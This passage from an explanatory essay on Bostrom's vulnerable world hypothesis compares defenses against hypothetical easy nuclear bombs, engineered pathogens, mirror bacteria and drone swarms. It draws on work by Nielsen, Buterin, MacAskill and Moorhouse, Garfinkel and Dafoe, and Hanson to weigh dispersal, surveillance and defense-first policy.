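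But dispersal would let the police miss more attempts without more people dying. If they stopped 75 per cent of 400 attempts a year, as the British authorities have done with terrorist plots, the remaining 100 small bombs would kill about 10 million people a year in today's cities, but 500,000 to a million in a suburban world. To get the death toll that low without dispersal, the police would have to stop about 98 or 99 per cent of attempts. The strongest argument for dispersal is that it would make ordinary policing nearly good enough, which would reduce the need for anything like the High-tech Panopticon.

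Hydrogen bombs weaken the argument but don't refute it. If there were 100 attempted hydrogen bomb attacks a year in a suburban world and police stopped the same 75 per cent, the rest would kill 8 to 16 million people a year. Police would have to stop 99 per cent to cut that to around half a million, which would probably take a lot of surveillance.

Dispersal would also restrict freedom. American planners in the 1950s worried that relocated factories would attract houses and shops and become new targets, so Milwaukee's planners wanted to keep main roads away from the factories. They also proposed banning new buildings in the city center except as replacements, and expected to have to defend some of their measures in the Supreme Court. A world with easy nukes would need rules like these permanently, and would also have to limit universities, hospitals, markets, stadiums and any other place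 where thousands of people gather.

Rules against living close together would be hardest to keep when they were working. After a few years without an attack, people would have the same reasons to move closer together as the Japanese had after 1945, and the first town to allow it would grow rich.

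## Does the example show that defense can fail against real technologies?

Defense can fail against real technologies, but ordinary nuclear weapons show this better than Bostrom's imaginary ones. The easy nukes example imagines a weapon that is both impossible to defend against and easy to make, but it is not evidence that such a weapon exists. Engineered pathogens come closest because one release might be enough to devastate civilization, though they spread slowly enough for people to protect themselves.

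### Conceivable, possible and likely

To show that a technology is conceivable, someone only has to describe it without contradiction, as Bostrom does. Showing that it is physically possible takes an argument from physics or a working example, and showing that it is likely also takes some idea of how often such technologies are discovered.

As far as anyone knows, the glass-and-battery bomb is physically impossible. But if a state built a hydrogen bomb and hid it in a city, no shelter or interceptor could save the city. Nobody has found a weapon like this that almost anyone can make.

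Nielsen tries to show that our universe allows a technology that no defense can answer. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread sands of magnesium grains, thinly coated in inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers most fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants understood this chemistry, anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the sands and consumed everything in its path.

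Nielsen did only basic checks, but the burning is realistic. A kilogram of magnesium burning in carbon dioxide releases about 17 million joules, roughly as much as a kilogram of dry wood burning in air. It is harder to explain why the planet hasn't burned already, since a lava flow or a large meteorite would probably ignite the sand too. Nielsen's usual answer is that deliberate search finds arrangements chance would miss, but that is weak here because hot rock is common. The example makes it plausible that physics allows an easy way to ruin some world, but not necessarily Earth.

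Past inventions don't reveal much about how likely a black ball is. Suppose every invention has the same unknown chance of being one, and that all values of this chance seemed equally plausible at the start. After *n* inventions without a black ball, the probability of at least one among the next *m* is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

If humanity makes as many inventions in the future as it has so far, this comes to about one half. For a tenth as many, it is about 9 per cent. But these figures depend heavily on the starting assumption, and someone who started out thinking that black balls are very rare would get much lower ones. Later inventions may also be more dangerous than earlier ones.

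Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible technologies, most of which people will never discover. Even if somebody invented a cheap way to wipe out humanity, that would not prove the discovery had been nearly inevitable.

### The features that defeat defense

Defense fails against the easy bomb because the bomb acts instantly, gives no warning, destroys any nearby building, and costs far less to make than to defend against.

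In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought list several destructive technologies that might be coming, including engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny armed drones, and much larger nuclear arsenals. Another is atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products molecule by molecule and could make other weapons, such as mirror bacteria (hypothetical bacteria made from mirror images of the usual molecules). The table compares three of these technologies with easy nukes.

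| | Easy nukes | Engineered pathogen | Mirror bacteria | Insect-sized drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until most of the harm | Seconds | Weeks to years | Probably years | Minutes to hours |
| Warning | A flash | First patients, or traces in sewage | Unexplained infections | First drones |
| Simplest effective barrier | Hundreds of meters of rock | A good mask or air filter | The same for people, but nothing for forests | A wall or strong netting |
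| Attacks needed to devastate civilization | Dozens to thousands | Perhaps one | Perhaps one | One enormous attack, or many |

Drones most resemble the easy bomb in speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. They give each drone's dimensions as 4 by 4 by 2 centimeters but its volume as 16 cubic centimeters, when it should be 32. At the correct volume, 8.2 billion drones would take up about 262,000 cubic meters, almost exactly the size of their example hangar, so the claim just about holds if the drones are packed without gaps. But even at $10 each, the drones would cost $82 billion, which makes them a weapon for states. A solid wall would also give people some protection from them.

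### Engineered pathogens

Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" takes five semi-skilled people a year of work, the same as his moderately easy bomb, but it produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks this technology would probably destroy civilization within a few years if the semi-anarchic default condition continued.

He points out that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons. If two such groups appeared every ten years and each had an even chance of success, the median time to the first release would be about seven years. More groups would presumably try if they knew the work was that easy, so "a few years" is a reasonable estimate. Civilization could survive the police missing several easy-nukes bombers a year, but missing even one bio-doom group could cause it to collapse.

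However, a pathogen needs people to pass it on, and this gives defenders an opportunity that a bomb does not. An outbreak grows only if each patient infects more than one other person on average. If each would infect *R* people without protection, and protective measures prevent a share *e* of infections, the outbreak shrinks when

*R* × (1 − *e*) < 1.

Imperfect measures can therefore add up to a complete defense. If each patient would infect six others, three independent measures that each halve transmission reduce that number to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. For a disease as contagious as measles, where each patient infects about 15 others, the same three measures reduce the number only to about 1.9, so a fourth is needed. Ridenour's argument against air defense doesn't apply here, because a few infections can get through without causing a disaster.

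Slowing the spread of a disease also helps if people use the time to make a vaccine. In 2020, the first vaccinations outside trials came about eleven months after the coronavirus's genetic sequence was published. In 2021, the G7 governments backed a goal of cutting this to 100 days for the next pandemic. If cases double every three days, they double 33 times in 100 days, which would turn one case into more than the population of the world. If masks and filters slow the doubling to every ten days, one case becomes about a thousand in the same time, and the vaccine arrives early enough to help.

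Protection is also fairly cheap. A reusable respirator costs perhaps $25, so one for everyone on Earth would cost around $200 billion, about a seventieth of the price of blast shelters for them all. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling better protective equipment, building systems to identify and track new pathogens, and installing far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills airborne microbes but hardly penetrates human skin.

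The defense might still fail. HIV spread for decades before doctors noticed AIDS in 1981. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that engineers might make a pathogen that spreads faster than natural ones, stays dormant for longer, resists treatment and kills nearly everyone it infects. They think a single release could kill most people on Earth unless governments had made very substantial preparations. Nobody knows whether one organism can combine all these properties. Even if one can, it would differ from an easy bomb, because no amount of preparation would save a city from the bomb.

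Restriction is also more promising for pathogens than for glass and batteries. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. He also suggests background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of equipment, but cautions that such measures cover only some threats and may not work forever.

### Mirror bacteria

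Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life makes its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and they have to cut up a microbe's proteins to mount a full response. Mirror proteins would have the wrong shapes to be recognized and would resist being cut. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria.

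In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. The group, which included some who had worked toward making mirror cells, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. The scientists thought making such bacteria would take at least a decade and major technical advances, so it is not yet easy in Bostrom's sense.

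People would have some defenses. Masks and filters stop particles regardless of their handedness, and chemists could make mirror-image versions of some antibiotics. But nobody can filter the air in a forest or give antibiotics to every wild animal. The main hope for ecosystems is that most food in nature would have the wrong handedness for the bacteria, which might slow their growth. The scientists doubted this would be enough, because some nutrients have no handedness.

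If the scientists who warn about mirror bacteria are right, these bacteria may be the best real candidate for a technology with no complete defense. But scientists recognized the danger years before anyone could make them, and physicists in 1933 could not do the same for nuclear energy. In terms of Bostrom's urn, we can tell this ball's color from its texture before we draw it. Researchers could also give up the specific goal of making mirror bacteria, and there is little reason to think that society would lose much if they did.

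### The case for building defenses first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of a defense-first approach. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that one version of a civilization's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. His examples include London's deadly smog of 1952 and the damage to the ozone layer. He stresses that the fixes took deliberate effort. He calls his approach "d/acc", with *d* for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration.

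His main argument is political. In *d/acc* (2025), he writes that free and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy. When attack is easier, he expects either a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest, or a self-appointed protector who takes power permanently. He opposes Bostrom's "freedom tag" because central authorities are often a source of danger, and he notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic. He also thinks that slowing technology down "cannot work forever", since whoever cheats gets ahead, although he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. If central control and delay eventually fail, the only lasting solution is to make protection easier than attack.

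Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 to show what this could look like. Pocket air testers can detect a new virus the day after scientists publish its sequence, and filters already clean most indoor air. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The disease could have been five times as bad as Covid, but it disappears within two months.

This is plausible if the filters prevent a large share of infections. If the 60 per cent infected nobody and everyone else behaved as usual, the outbreak would shrink only if each patient would otherwise have infected fewer than 2.5 people. For a virus as contagious as measles, the filters would have to prevent about five-sixths of infections to get below that number.

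Buterin's environmental examples are less relevant to sudden threats. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, four years after the great smog. At 400 easy-nukes attacks a year, 1,600 bombs would go off in that time. He also observes that many "islands of civilization" would survive an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. This is a good reason to doubt that either would cause extinction, but killing 15 per cent of humanity would be enough to meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

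Buterin describes the likely political result of a weapon that permanently favors attack, but he doesn't offer a remedy. Bostrom expects a similar result, since he thinks only strong policing and global governance could stabilize a world with such a weapon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how common such weapons are and how far anyone can trust a central authority.

Buterin accepts delay when a defense needs time. In case superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, he suggests a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorization every week. He calls this a stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer now. The same reasoning would justify delaying a dangerous pathogen while builders install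 air filters, but not delaying an easy bomb for which no defense is coming.

Someone also has to pay for the defenses. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay. He suggests taxing technologies that harm others, and Buterin proposes legal liability and new ways to fund public goods. Neither has shown how to make protection reliably profitable.

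Unlike air filters, some defenses are dangerous in themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a state with a truly effective missile defense could launch a nuclear first strike without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the defense was ready.

### How attack and defense change with scale

Spending more on both attack and defense can shift the advantage from one to the other. A wall along half of a border does little good, because an invader can go around it, but a wall twice as long covers the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growing investment on both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

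One of their models concerns flaws in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find *k* of them at random. The attacker can exploit only flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is

*k* × (1 − *k*/10).

If each side finds one flaw, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. This rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. Better automated tools might therefore help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run.

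Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers one point of attack must be able to stop the attack there. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. When investment is lower, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. The attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at even one point, and fail if it fails at every point.

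Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. If an attacker fires *A* missiles and a defender fires *D* interceptors, the expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*),

where *P* is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile and *Q* is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. Doubling both *A* and *D* doubles the hits. If interceptors work nine times out of ten and every other missile hits, a defender who fires one interceptor at each of 100 missiles suffers ten hits, and one who does the same against 1,000 suffers a hundred. A solid wall of interceptors would solve the problem, but they would get in one another's way.

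Drones might be different because they can hover, coordinate and each stop several attackers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this research when they suggest that drones may favor attack. But Garfinkel and Dafoe also think it is plausible, though far from certain, that large enough swarms would eventually favor defense.

Easy nukes fails a more basic condition. A shelter, however well built, cannot protect a place when the bomb goes off inside it, so a city gains little by covering every point with shelters. (The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so this alone doesn't prove that defense must lose.)

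Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions seem to apply to these attacks. A good filter or mask can stop infection at a particular place, and the number of people and rooms to protect is large but finite. Defenders can end an outbreak without protecting all of them. This supports Buterin's optimism about pandemics. But mirror bacteria could also attack soil, crops and wild animals, which nobody could protect completely.

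### If AI speeds up research

The order in which threats and protections arrive may depend on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, although the same progress would bring better protection.

They expect the speed-up to be greatest where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, as in computational biology, and smaller where experiments are slow, as in drug development. This could be bad for defense, because someone might design a pathogen quickly while a vaccine still had to go through trials. But the designer would also need laboratory work to find out whether the pathogen behaved as intended, so attackers would face some delay too.

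Institutions may slow protection down further. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an American advisory meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. An unchecked outbreak that doubles every three days could grow about a thousandfold in a month. Masks, air filters and far-UVC lamps have an advantage because people can put them in place before anyone knows which pathogen is coming.

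### Friendly and vulnerable worlds

Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, an optimistic alternative to Bostrom's, holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to make its own end nearly inevitable. Nielsen allows for a range of positions between the two hypotheses.

Nielsen and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because they use different thresholds. Nielsen's is the extinction of civilization, while Bostrom's is a disaster as bad as losing 15 per cent of humanity. If easy bombs repeatedly killed a fifth of humanity but never everyone, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and might still be friendly by Nielsen's.

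For most of his life, Nielsen implicitly accepted the friendly view. He thought governments should ban harmful products such as leaded gasoline and asbestos, but not the basic research behind them. He now doubts that scientists should explore openly and aggressively forever. He also finds that many people refuse to discuss whether simple and immensely destructive techniques exist, and so in effect accept the friendly view without defending it.

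He points out that danger depends on facts about the world as well as on physics, so the question is partly practical. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building codes. Smallpox was terrible in Europe, but together with other new diseases it killed a far larger share of people in the Americas, where nobody had immunity. People can change some of these facts. Clean indoor air would make an engineered virus less dangerous, so the world could become safer without any change in what is physically possible. It is harder to make a bomb less dangerous in this way, since people would have to move out of their cities.

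### Extreme cases and policy

Robin Hanson warns in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that "bad cases make bad law." This is partly because people can imagine unlikely disasters that stronger government would prevent as well as ones it would cause, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other.

Suppose worldwide surveillance cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 1.2 billion people from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would save six million lives on average. But if it also raised the chance of an equally deadly tyranny by more than half a percentage point, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody can estimate either chance that precisely.

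Hanson adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gives nanotechnology as an example. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might consume all life on Earth. When the American government began to fund nanotechnology heavily in the early 2000s, prominent scientists dismissed such machines as impossible and complained that the idea frightened the public. Most of the money went to ordinary materials science, and the argument did little to settle whether the danger was real. Hanson suggests improving governance in general, so that people can get more of the benefits of technology with less of the harm.

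His warning is strongest against measures that only an extreme case would justify. The High-tech Panopticon would reduce ordinary crime, but few people would accept cameras around their necks for that alone. The warning applies less to better ventilation and air filters, which would prevent colds and flu every winter even if nobody ever released an engineered virus.
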